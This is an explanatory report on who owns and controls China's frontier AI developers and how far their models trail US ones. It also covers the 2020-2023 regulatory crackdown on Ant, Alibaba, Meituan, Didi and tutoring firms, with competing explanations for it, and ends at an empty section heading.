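# State-Directed and Private Frontier AI Development in China: State-Owned Enterprises, Golden Shares and the 2021 Tech Crackdown

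## Who builds advanced AI in China, and who owns the builders

China is the chief rival of the United States in building general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Private companies, many of them still run by their founders, train most of China's strongest models. The state owns telephone companies that train models, funds laboratories that do the same, holds stakes in private developers, and can give orders through its regulators to any company in China. Between 2020 and 2023, regulators acted against the country's most valuable private technology companies in what the foreign press called the tech crackdown. Officials have since made AI a national priority and put public money into it.

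Observers disagree about how to describe this mixture. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of the share registers of five leading start-ups, rejects the choice between "private" and "state-owned" because founders, large internet companies and government bodies all own stakes in the same firms. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) summarises the arrangement with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. In Yu's account, the stage consists of power plants, data-centre hubs in the western provinces, Chinese-made chips with guaranteed buyers and a planned supply of engineers, and state and private firms compete on it.

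### Four groups of developers

In a state-owned enterprise (SOE), a government body holds a controlling stake and the Party or the state appoints the leaders. China Telecom and China Mobile are SOEs that provide telephone and internet service nationwide. Both have large data centres and train their own language models.

Publicly funded laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen work more like research institutes than businesses. They get most of their money from the government, publish their research and have no outside shareholders.

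The private platforms are the big internet companies. Alibaba built its business on online shopping, Tencent on messaging and games, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, on short video. They fund model training with profits from those businesses and own cloud services that can run the models. Alibaba's Qwen models are the best known abroad.

The independent start-ups have no such business to support them. WireScreen names five leaders: DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng built out of his hedge fund; Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models; StepFun; MiniMax; and Zhipu, also called Z.ai, maker of the GLM models. None of the five began as an SOE. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University's computer-science department in 2019. It and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, while the other three were still unlisted in August.

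Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both sell competing models. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6%. The start-ups also receive public money. The House Homeland Security Committee found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers carry heavy losses. The committee's report argues for a tougher American policy, which may have influenced its findings, but WireScreen's review of company records supports those on state funds and state shareholders.

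People also move between these kinds of organizations. In February 2025 The Wire China, a news magazine, listed 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. WireScreen counted 16 who had worked at Microsoft, most of them at the research lab it opened in Beijing in 1998. The lab's alumni now run start-ups, hold senior posts at Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and head the Beijing Academy. WireScreen sorted the list into eight categories, from model builders to policymakers, none of which was for state-owned enterprises.

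### Shares, votes and orders

The question of who owns a Chinese company can be about economic interest, voting rights or administrative authority. An economic interest is a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. Voting rights let their holder take part in choosing directors and approving major decisions. Administrative authority is a government agency's power to issue binding orders, which doesn't require owning shares.

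MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has a much larger share of the company's votes than of its stock. He held 22.7% of the shares through his vehicles after the company issued new stock in July 2026. Some of his shares carry extra votes, however, and he controlled 72.1% of the votes at the January listing. Other investors therefore have much less voting power than their stakes suggest. The Chinese state can also hold power beyond the size of its stake, through a golden share. This is a stake of usually 1% in a company's Chinese unit that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over content.

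Four agencies recur in this report. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises the central SOEs, including China Telecom and China Mobile, and exercises the state's rights as their owner. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data security and AI services open to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state planning agency and also houses the security review of foreign investment. Only SASAC derives its power over a company from shares, so the CAC can act against a start-up that has no state investment.

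Many Chinese technology groups have an offshore holding company at the top, usually registered in the Cayman Islands. Founders and foreign venture funds hold their shares in this company, which also sells the stock if the group goes public. Below it there is typically a Hong Kong company, and below that a mainland operating company that holds the licences, employs the staff and earns the revenue. The offshore company controls the operating company either by owning its equity or, in industries where Chinese law restricts foreign ownership, through contracts that pass profits and control upward. Domestic investors, including government bodies, generally buy shares in the operating company.

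A fund with 10% of the operating company does not necessarily own 10% of the group, so a percentage means little unless one knows which layer it refers to. Anyone can look up the operating company in China's corporate registry, but the Cayman register generally stays closed unless the company lists its shares. Nearly all of WireScreen's figures therefore describe operating companies. MiniMax is the exception, since its parent company trades in Hong Kong.

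The registered shareholder is often a fund, with other funds behind it. Analysts then calculate a look-through stake by multiplying the stakes down the chain. If a city's finance bureau owns 20% of a fund, and the fund owns 10% of an operating company, the bureau's look-through stake is 2%. That figure measures the bureau's economic interest. The bureau has no vote in the company, because the fund's manager votes the whole 10%. When a newspaper reports that the state "owns" some share of a Chinese start-up, the number may be a look-through stake.

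Several companies are now moving away from this offshore structure. StepFun dismantled its offshore layer in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step before listing in Hong Kong. Zhipu listed as a company incorporated in China. WireScreen expects only MiniMax, of the five, to keep a parent abroad, and attributes the change to pressure from regulators. When a company gives up its offshore parent, its foreign and domestic shareholders move onto one register under Chinese company law.

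### What "frontier-level" means, and how far behind China is

A frontier-level model is a general-purpose model whose measured ability is close to that of the world's best models at the time. A model that led the field in 2024 would be unremarkable now. Any single test is a poor guide to ability, since developers can train for it and strong models soon reach full marks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to address this by combining many tests into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best published score in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

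Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It measures the gap as the time between an American model reaching a given score on its index of model capabilities and a Chinese model matching it. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model at the front of the index during that period was American. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 when it came out in early November 2025, a little under seven months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score in mid-April.

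For 2026 the estimates spread out:

- In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing office, ran DeepSeek V4 through nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that developers could not have seen. CAISI placed it about eight months behind the leading American models and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.
- Also in May, Epoch AI put the lag of the best open-weight models (those that anyone may download and run) behind the best closed ones at four months on average since January. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but this is a comparison of release policies and not of countries.
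- In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects thought the distance had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, was less impressed, and pointed out that a preliminary, unofficial index score put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.
- In November Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, went back to six to nine months.

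The latest figures are worse for China. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on an index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Part of the increase comes from a new edition of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to questions that are not public and 55% to long tasks that a model must carry out as an agent. Chinese models do worse on research and software engineering tasks of that kind. But Huxiu also found that, over a recent period of little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 to 18. New weights alone would not produce that pattern, because American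 companies were also releasing stronger models faster.

Chinese developers used to make up for this with lower prices, but they are losing that advantage too. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Such percentages are nearly meaningless on scales with an arbitrary zero. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese and American scores on Epoch AI's index were about 145 and 154, a difference of 6 percent. But Epoch AI measured the frontier as rising by 14 points a year, so those nine points represented more than seven months of progress. The gap is better measured in months, although it varies by subject. On cybersecurity, Barry calculated in *Open-weight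 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that China's best private developers trail the frontier by six to nine months, with a good chance that the true gap is at the upper end. There is no agreed threshold for calling a model frontier-level, but since no private Chinese developer does better than this, an SOE or state laboratory would need a similarly small gap for its models to qualify.

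### Chips, rented computers and borrowed answers

Some of the gap has nothing to do with who owns a developer. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the United States restricts the sale of the best ones to China. Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch found that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. This is consistent with Dan Wang's estimate of a sevenfold American advantage.

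Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, cannot make up the shortfall. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the power of each chip by the number produced and concluded that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so it expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. Some get them illegally. Trade data summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

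Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity by counting and measuring cooling units in satellite photographs, since the heat a building must shed shows how much electricity its computers can draw. The paper puts the capacity of four buildings at 286 megawatts. From Huawei's sales in the preceding months, it infers that the three buildings already running hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit. The total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is far below Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has about fourteen times Horinger's estimated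 capacity.

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting computers abroad. Before the latest US restrictions, the *South China Morning Post* put this remote capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' Russian account of its report, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but a US rule on overseas computing, which took effect on 19 November 2026, puts that growth in doubt. Reuters has described delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, two companies with quite different shareholders.

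The last limit the developers share is on data. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, and cited federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the output of American models. American companies now try to block the practice, and Huxiu lists those barriers and the chip embargo among the reasons for China's poor autumn.

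It is hard to tell how much of Chinese models' capability comes from distillation. They have trailed continuously since 2023, as models trained on another model's answers tend to do, but a shortage of chips would produce the same record. Lambert attributed Kimi K3 to Moonshot's steady work on scaling up data, algorithms and training environments, and copying alone is unlikely to explain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The committee's "much" may be right, but it doesn't quantify the effect.

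These limits affect every group, but not equally, which makes it hard to compare state and private developers. Yu describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steer state-linked clouds and data centres away from Nvidia and towards Chinese chips. An SOE that follows such guidance must use weaker hardware and buggy software, while a private rival may still be training on Nvidia chips in a rented data centre overseas. If the SOE's model is worse, the cause could be bad management or the chips. American sanctions also affect some developers more than others. Zhipu and the Beijing Academy are both on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to export American technology to them.

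Not everyone has the same goal, either. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence, a machine that would match people in all areas. A carrier that builds a dependable model for hospitals or government offices may be doing what its owner asked and still not rank highly on Epoch's index.

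## Ant, Didi and the tutoring companies: what regulators did from 2020 to 2023

Between November 2020 and July 2023, Chinese officials stopped the largest share offering ever planned, fined Ant, Alibaba, Didi and Meituan a total of 36.8 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion), and ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits. They acted by administrative authority, and no single law or agency governed the campaign. A stock exchange, the financial regulators, SAMR, the CAC and the Party leadership each acted in their own field. Some of the companies recovered far better than others.

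### Ant Group: from a halted listing to a new structure

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps. Alibaba created the business and owned about a third of it in 2020. By then, Ant also sold consumer loans, investment funds and insurance through the app. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) described the offering as the world's biggest.

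Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai on 24 October, the day after Ant had settled its share price. Interconnected's *Jack Ma Bund Finance Summit Speech* gives the full text in English. Ma compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, to a club for old people. He argued that China barely had a financial system, so rules against systemic risk addressed the wrong problem. He accused banks of thinking like pawnshops because they lent against collateral instead of using data to judge who would repay. He also compared financial regulation to running an airport with a railway station's methods.

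Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives on 2 November. The same day, the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. According to its prospectus, Ant kept only about 2% of its consumer lending on its own books and passed the rest to banks and other investors. Under the draft, Ant would have needed much more capital for the same amount of lending, and its profits would have looked more like a bank's.

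The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the summons and the changed regulatory environment, and found that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or the rules on disclosure. The decision was based on Article 26 of the trial measures for share offerings on the exchange's technology board and Article 60 of the exchange's own review rules. The reasoning had some substance, because investors had ordered shares based on a prospectus written before the draft rules appeared. *Bourses Halt Ant's Blockbuster IPO Days Before Trading Debut* (Du, 2020) reported that the Hong Kong half of the offering stopped as well. On 5 November, Ant and its underwriters announced refunds.

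The speech is the usual explanation for the timing, and a connection is plausible because the summons came nine days later. But officials are unlikely to have written the lending rules in that time, so they had probably begun to tighten regulation before Ma spoke. The speech may have affected when and how abruptly they acted.

On 26 December, four financial regulators called Ant in for talks. In *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, published by the People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, Pan said Ant's faults included weak corporate governance, disregard for compliance rules, excluding competitors and harming consumers. He also accused Ant of regulatory arbitrage, or arranging its business to avoid stricter rules. He traced the regulators' demands to recent meetings of the Politburo and the Central Economic Work Conference, where Party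 leaders had called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly" expansion of capital.

The same agencies announced a restructuring plan on 12 April 2021, which Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) translates line by line:

- Ant had to give Alipay users a wider choice of payment methods and remove improper links between the app and its own credit products, Huabei (a virtual credit card) and Jiebei (a small-loan service).
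- It had to obtain a licence for personal credit reporting, which its scoring service lacked, and collect only the personal data it needed.
- The whole group had to apply to become a financial holding company, so that regulators would supervise every subsidiary that handled finance.
- It had to correct violations in its lending, insurance and wealth-management businesses and limit its use of borrowed money.
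- It had to shrink Yu'ebao, a money-market fund that had once been the largest in the world.

The third demand mattered most for Ant's value. Ant had presented itself as a technology company that connected borrowers with banks, and investors generally pay more for such a company's profits than for a lender's. As a holding company, Ant would have to meet capital requirements and let regulators supervise its internal dealings. The regulators said openly that a company must not use technology as camouflage for breaking financial rules.

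Ant moved Huabei and Jiebei into a licensed consumer-finance subsidiary. On 30 December 2022, regulators approved a $1.5 billion capital plan for the subsidiary. The plan also made a company owned by the Hangzhou government the subsidiary's second-largest shareholder. On 7 January 2023, Ant announced that Ma would give up control.

Ma had never needed a majority of Ant's stock to control it. Two investment partnerships together owned 53.46% of Ant, and both took their instructions from a small consultancy company in which Ma held 34% and had the deciding voice. He could therefore direct all 53.46% of the votes. Under the new arrangement the two partnerships vote independently, and Ma is one of five people with equal stakes in the company that runs one of them, which owns 31.04% of Ant. Global Times' *Ant Group optimizes corporate structure as Jack Ma's voting share drops* puts his remaining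 voting power at 6.208%. That is simply a fifth of the block:

20% × 31.04% = 6.208%

The calculation resembles a look-through stake, and it somewhat overstates what Ma can do alone, since he needs allies among the other four to direct any of the 31.04%. His claim on Ant's profits did not change. Alibaba Group's *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders' Voting Structure* (2023), a notice to the Hong Kong exchange, stated that the two partnerships' economic interests were unchanged. In their published demands of 2020 and 2021, regulators asked for better corporate governance but did not mention Ma's votes, so if they told him to step back, they did so privately.

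The change of control also delayed any new listing, because exchanges make a company wait after its controlling shareholder changes. TechNode's *Jack Ma gives up control of Ant Group* (2023) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters that Ant had no plans to list.

On 7 July 2023 the financial regulators concluded their action against Ant by announcing a penalty of 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income, for violations in corporate governance, consumer protection and several lines of business. They also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, a mutual-aid scheme for its users, which Ant had already shut in 2021. The penalty was less than 3% of the $35 billion offering that Ant had lost. Tencent's payment company, Tenpay, received a penalty of 2.4 billion yuan on the same day, according to Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023).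 The regulators also fined two state-controlled companies, Postal Savings Bank and the insurer PICC Property and Casualty.

### Alibaba and Meituan: how SAMR calculated its fines

While Ant was being restructured, SAMR pursued a separate case against Alibaba over its online shopping business. In December 2020 it opened an investigation into exclusive dealing, which Chinese merchants called "choosing one of two". Alibaba had been stopping merchants on its platforms from also selling through competitors. The practice was long-standing, DW reported, and new SAMR rules in February 2021 stated explicitly that it was illegal. Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law already barred dominant companies from restricting, without a valid reason, whom their trading partners deal with.

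The law allows a fine of between 1% and 10% of a company's sales in the previous year. SAMR used Alibaba's sales within China in 2019, the last full year before the investigation opened, and chose a rate of 4%:

455.712 billion yuan × 4% = 18.228 billion yuan

The law allowed SAMR to fine Alibaba between 4.6 billion and 45.6 billion yuan. Mondaq's *Alibaba Fined 18.2 Billion Yuan for Monopoly* explains that SAMR based the rate on the nature, extent and duration of the violation. The law has no formula for converting these factors into a rate, so SAMR had wide discretion. The 18.2 billion yuan fine was in the lower half of the permitted range, but it was still three times the previous Chinese antitrust record of 6.088 billion yuan, set in 2015, according to the law firm Han Kun.

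SAMR announced the decision on 10 April 2021. It ordered Alibaba to stop the practice and to file compliance reports for several years, and Alibaba accepted the penalty. Three days later SAMR, the CAC and the tax administration called 34 internet companies to a joint meeting. In October 2021 SAMR used the same method to fine Meituan, the largest food-delivery company, for pressing restaurants into exclusive contracts. The fine was 3.442 billion yuan, or 3% of Meituan's 2020 sales in China.

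These were the most conventional cases of the campaign. SAMR identified the conduct and the articles of law it violated, published each company's turnover and the percentage of it used to set the fine, and let both companies keep their existing business and owners.

### Didi: a New York listing and a cybersecurity review

Didi, which operates China's largest ride-hailing service, listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, and on 9 July it extended the order to 25 more of its apps. People who already had the app could still book rides. The CAC also opened reviews of two other companies that had listed in the United States in June, the freight platform Full Truck Alliance and the recruitment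 company Kanzhun.

Didi had reportedly ignored official warnings to postpone the listing, according to Webster (2022), *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, which translates the CAC's decision and its answers to journalists. The listing was almost certainly the trigger, given the two-day interval, but the CAC did not mention it in either document. It did accuse Didi of refusing clear instructions from regulators and pretending to comply, which may refer to the listing, but it withheld the details on grounds of national security.

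The cybersecurity review rules then in force fit the Didi case poorly because they mainly covered purchases of equipment and services by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks. The CAC proposed an amendment on 10 July 2021, eight days after opening the review. Since February 2022, platforms that hold personal information on more than a million users have had to apply for a review before listing abroad. Under that rule, Didi would have had to apply before selling shares in New York in June 2021.

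Two new laws took effect during the investigation. The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, requires officials to classify data by its importance to the economy and national security, and imposes stricter duties on companies that hold more important data. It also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. This is awkward for a company listed in New York, because American regulators may ask for its records.

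The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, generally requires companies to have consent or another legal ground for using information about individuals. They must collect no more than their purpose requires and take extra care with sensitive data such as faces and precise locations. For serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to 5% of its previous year's revenue. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017, which covers the security of networks and the data on them, had no comparable penalty linked to revenue.

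On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The regulator had found 16 violations, some dating from 2015. Didi had taken almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, collected 107 million items of facial-recognition data and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. The CAC counted 64.7 billion items of illegally handled information in total, but 54 billion of those concerned one practice, analysing where passengers intended to travel without clearly telling them. The total is a poor measure of how serious the case was, because the screenshots and unencrypted identity numbers added little to it but were harder to excuse in a taxi app.

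Unlike SAMR, the CAC did not publish how it calculated the fine. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts it at more than 4% of Didi's annual revenue, close to the 5% ceiling. The executives' fines were the maximum the personal information law allows for an individual. Didi's own fine was so large that it almost certainly rests on the same law, which took effect four months after the review began. The CAC avoided the question of retroactive punishment by treating Didi's conduct as a single course of violations that continued into 2022.

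The CAC extended the penalty beyond the mainland operating companies to Didi Global Inc., the Cayman Islands company whose shares had traded in New York, on the ground that it had the final say over every business line in China. Its offshore registration did not protect it, because its revenue, staff and executives were in China.

Didi had left the New York exchange several weeks before the fine. It announced in December 2021 that it would delist, shareholders approved the plan on 23 May 2022, and its shares left the exchange in June. The CAC allowed Didi to register new users again in January 2023, 18 months after the ban, and the apps returned to the stores. Didi kept its business and its management.

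### Tutoring: an order that removed the business

The tutoring companies could not recover in the same way. Before 2021 several were worth billions of dollars on foreign exchanges, and families paid them to prepare children for the exams that decide entry to good schools. On 21 May 2021 a Party reform commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved a plan to restrict them, according to the Ministry of Education. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan on 24 July as *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021).

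Despite its mild title, the document was an order to officials nationwide. It covered tutoring in school subjects during the nine years of compulsory education. Local governments could approve no new companies of this kind and had to register all existing ones as non-profits. Tutoring companies could no longer raise money on a stock market, and listed companies could no longer invest in them or buy their assets. The document also banned foreign investors from the industry, including those who held their stakes through the contracts that offshore holding structures rely on.

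The document also barred companies from teaching school subjects at weekends, on public holidays or in school vacations, which left weekday afternoons and evenings. Online lessons could last no more than 30 minutes and had to end by 9 p.m. Local authorities would guide prices, and the document restricted advertising.

New Oriental, one of the two largest tutoring companies, shows how the ban on foreign capital worked. Its listed Cayman Islands parent controlled, through contracts alone, the Chinese entities that ran most of its schools. Those entities brought in 99.9% of the group's revenue in the year to May 2021, according to New Oriental's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to American regulators. The contracts let foreign investors profit from the schools. The order prohibited such contracts for school-subject tutoring and required the companies providing it to become non-profits, so a company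 could keep teaching school subjects only if its shareholders gave up the profits from them.

A September 2021 circular gave tutoring companies until the end of the year to register as non-profits and barred them from enrolling students or charging fees until they had done so. New Oriental, TAL, Gaotu and others chose to leave the field. TAL told investors that the service it was closing made up a "substantial majority" of its revenue, according to TechNode's *Edtech firm TAL to stop tutoring services up to K-9* (2021). At New Oriental, the share was 50% to 60%.

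New Oriental's accounts show that revenue fell by 27.4% to $3.1 billion in the year to May 2022, and a profit of $334 million became a loss of $1.19 billion. The annual decline understates the effect, because the company kept teaching the banned classes until December 2021. In the last quarter of that financial year, after it had stopped, revenue was 56.8% lower than a year earlier, about what one would expect from the loss of half to three-fifths of the business. The number of schools and learning centres fell from 1,669 to 744, and fees that families had paid in advance halved from $1.9 billion. Share prices of large tutoring companies fell by almost 90%, according to Beijing Review (2021).

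The companies survived. At the end of May 2022 New Oriental still had about $4.2 billion in cash, deposits and short-term investments, and it planned to buy back up to $400 million of its own shares. It turned to courses for adults and university students, non-academic classes and learning devices. Its online subsidiary, Koolearn, began selling farm produce, partly through livestreams. But the company had lost the large and growing market in school subjects that its shareholders had invested in.

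This case also differed from the others in its legal form. The general offices issued a joint Party and government policy document, which ministries and local authorities then had to carry out. The legislature did not vote on it, and the general offices did not accuse any particular company of an offence, hold a hearing or impose a fine. Companies could not defend themselves by showing that they had met a published standard of conduct, because the order targeted the industry's existence as a profit-making business.

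### The end of the campaign

The main actions, in order of date, were:

| Company | Agency | Law or rule | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Shanghai Stock Exchange | Share-offering measures, Art. 26; exchange review rules, Art. 60 | Listing suspended | 3 Nov 2020 |
| Alibaba | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law | 18.228 billion yuan (4% of 2019 sales in China) | 10 Apr 2021 |
| Tutoring companies | General offices of the Party and State Council | Joint policy document | Non-profit status; no listings or foreign capital | 24 Jul 2021 |
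| Meituan | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law | 3.442 billion yuan (3% of 2020 sales in China) | 8 Oct 2021 |
| Didi | CAC | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | 8.026 billion yuan; 1 million yuan for each of two executives | 21 Jul 2022 |
| Ant | Central bank and other financial regulators | Rules on payments, consumer protection and governance | 7.123 billion yuan | 7 Jul 2023 |

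Fines made up the smaller part of the companies' losses. The four fines together came to less than a sixth of what Ant had hoped to raise, and the tutoring companies paid no fine under the order that closed their main business.

The first clear sign that the crackdown was ending came on 29 April 2022, when the Politburo called on officials to complete the "special rectification" of internet platforms and move to regular supervision. The change of policy did not cancel cases already under way, and Didi was fined three months later. That winter, regulators approved the capital plan for Ant's consumer-finance subsidiary and let Didi sign up new users.

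The financial regulators declared their part of the campaign over when they fined Ant in July 2023. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023), they said they had corrected most of the outstanding problems in platform companies' financial businesses and would move from concentrated rectification to "normalised supervision". Five days later Premier Li Qiang met executives of internet companies and promised predictable rules and lower compliance costs. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected the government to support private business more but remain determined to regulate it.

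The change did not extend to tutoring in school subjects. Xinhua's *China further eases students' academic burden* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Ministry of Education announced ten further measures to reduce pupils' workload and reaffirmed its strict oversight of such tutoring. The data laws also remain in force and apply to any company that collects personal information in China, including AI model developers.

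## Why the private technology companies were curbed, and what it did to AI

Chinese officials never gave a single reason for all these actions. The closest they came was a slogan about preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital". In DigiChina (2023), a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, an analyst from the consultancy Trivium China noted that the slogan appeared only after the campaign had started, and argued that it covered a collection of separate regulatory overhauls. Other observers have looked for a common cause. The cause matters to AI developers because the government has little reason to trouble them if it was acting on fears of a banking crisis in 2020, but might do so if it wanted to humble rich founders.

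### Six explanations

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who wrote *High Wire* (2024), a book on how China regulates its big technology companies, believes financial regulators had good reason to fear Ant. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that Ant's estimated value was about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's. In Zhang's view, Ant was valued at about four times as much as a financial company because of its image as a technology company. If borrowers stopped paying, the banks behind Ant's loans would have borne most of the losses. Regulators had also just watched peer-to-peer lending websites collapse, which cost investors 800 billion yuan, according to DigiChina. Many of those investors were ordinary savers.

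Others see the crackdown as overdue regulation. Creemers (2023), in *The Great Rectification*, argues that officials wanted to fix existing problems in the platform industry and fit it to a new development policy. Official actions in 2018 and 2019 support this. The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* notes that officials began drafting the Personal Information Protection Law in 2018, and that in 2019 the State Council listed the platforms' abuses and told each ministry which ones to tackle. MacroPolo's *Is There a Method Behind China's Tech Crackdown Madness?* (2021) adds that the government had merged three weaker agencies into SAMR in 2018. On this view, China was doing much the same as the European Union, whose privacy law has terms and penalties similar to those in China's.

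The Lowy Institute drew attention to foreign listings. Beijing did not want American regulators to have power over Chinese companies and their data, and it wanted the best companies to raise money in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Hong Kong.

Zhang also thinks a wish to reduce inequality connects many of the seemingly random policies introduced since 2020, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. Xi's slogan for this was "common prosperity". Platforms had made their founders billionaires while small merchants paid high fees and couriers worked for low pay. Tutoring companies sold an advantage in school to families who could afford it. Collier, who wrote a book on the campaign, names the companies' conspicuous wealth as one of its causes.

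A more political explanation is that the Party wanted control over private entrepreneurs. In a Carnegie podcast, Kardon and Rithmire (2025) discussed how the leadership uses markets to govern but dislikes the instability they bring. The Lowy Institute's *Xi's tech crackdown preserves socialism with Chinese characteristics* mentions the Party's need to eliminate "alternative power centers", though it also gives regulatory and geopolitical causes. Platform owners had money, data and a large audience, and Jack Ma had used his position to publicly ridicule the regulators.

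Finally, Beijing may have wanted to move talent and capital from consumer apps to chips and other "hard" technology. Noahpinion's *Why is China smashing its tech industry?* argues that a country preparing for conflict with the United States needs engines, materials and semiconductors more than shopping apps. It quotes Dan Wang, then at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, complaining that internet companies drew clever people from materials science and chipmaking into advertising and games. Xi had said in 2020 that China must never deindustrialise. *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector* (Hofman, 2021) accepts that this shift was the aim but warns that the crackdown could sap the industry's entrepreneurial energy.

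Each explanation leads one to expect different targets, agencies and dates:

| Explanation | Expected targets | Expected agency | Expected timing | Cases that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial risk | Lenders and payment companies | Financial regulators | As lending grows, or before a big listing | Didi, tutoring |
| Monopoly and late regulation | Dominant platforms | SAMR | Gradually, after 2018 | Tutoring |
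| Data and foreign listings | Companies with sensitive data and foreign shareholders | CAC | Around a listing abroad | Ant, Alibaba |
| Inequality | Companies that burden families or underpay workers | Party leadership and social ministries | After leaders took up "common prosperity" | Ant's halted listing, Didi |
| Control over founders | Rich and outspoken owners | Any, on orders from the top | After a public challenge | Tutoring, Tencent |
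| Hard technology | Consumer internet companies of any size | Any, in line with industrial plans | After US sanctions on Chinese companies in 2018 | Didi's timing, the sparing of small companies |

### How the explanations fare

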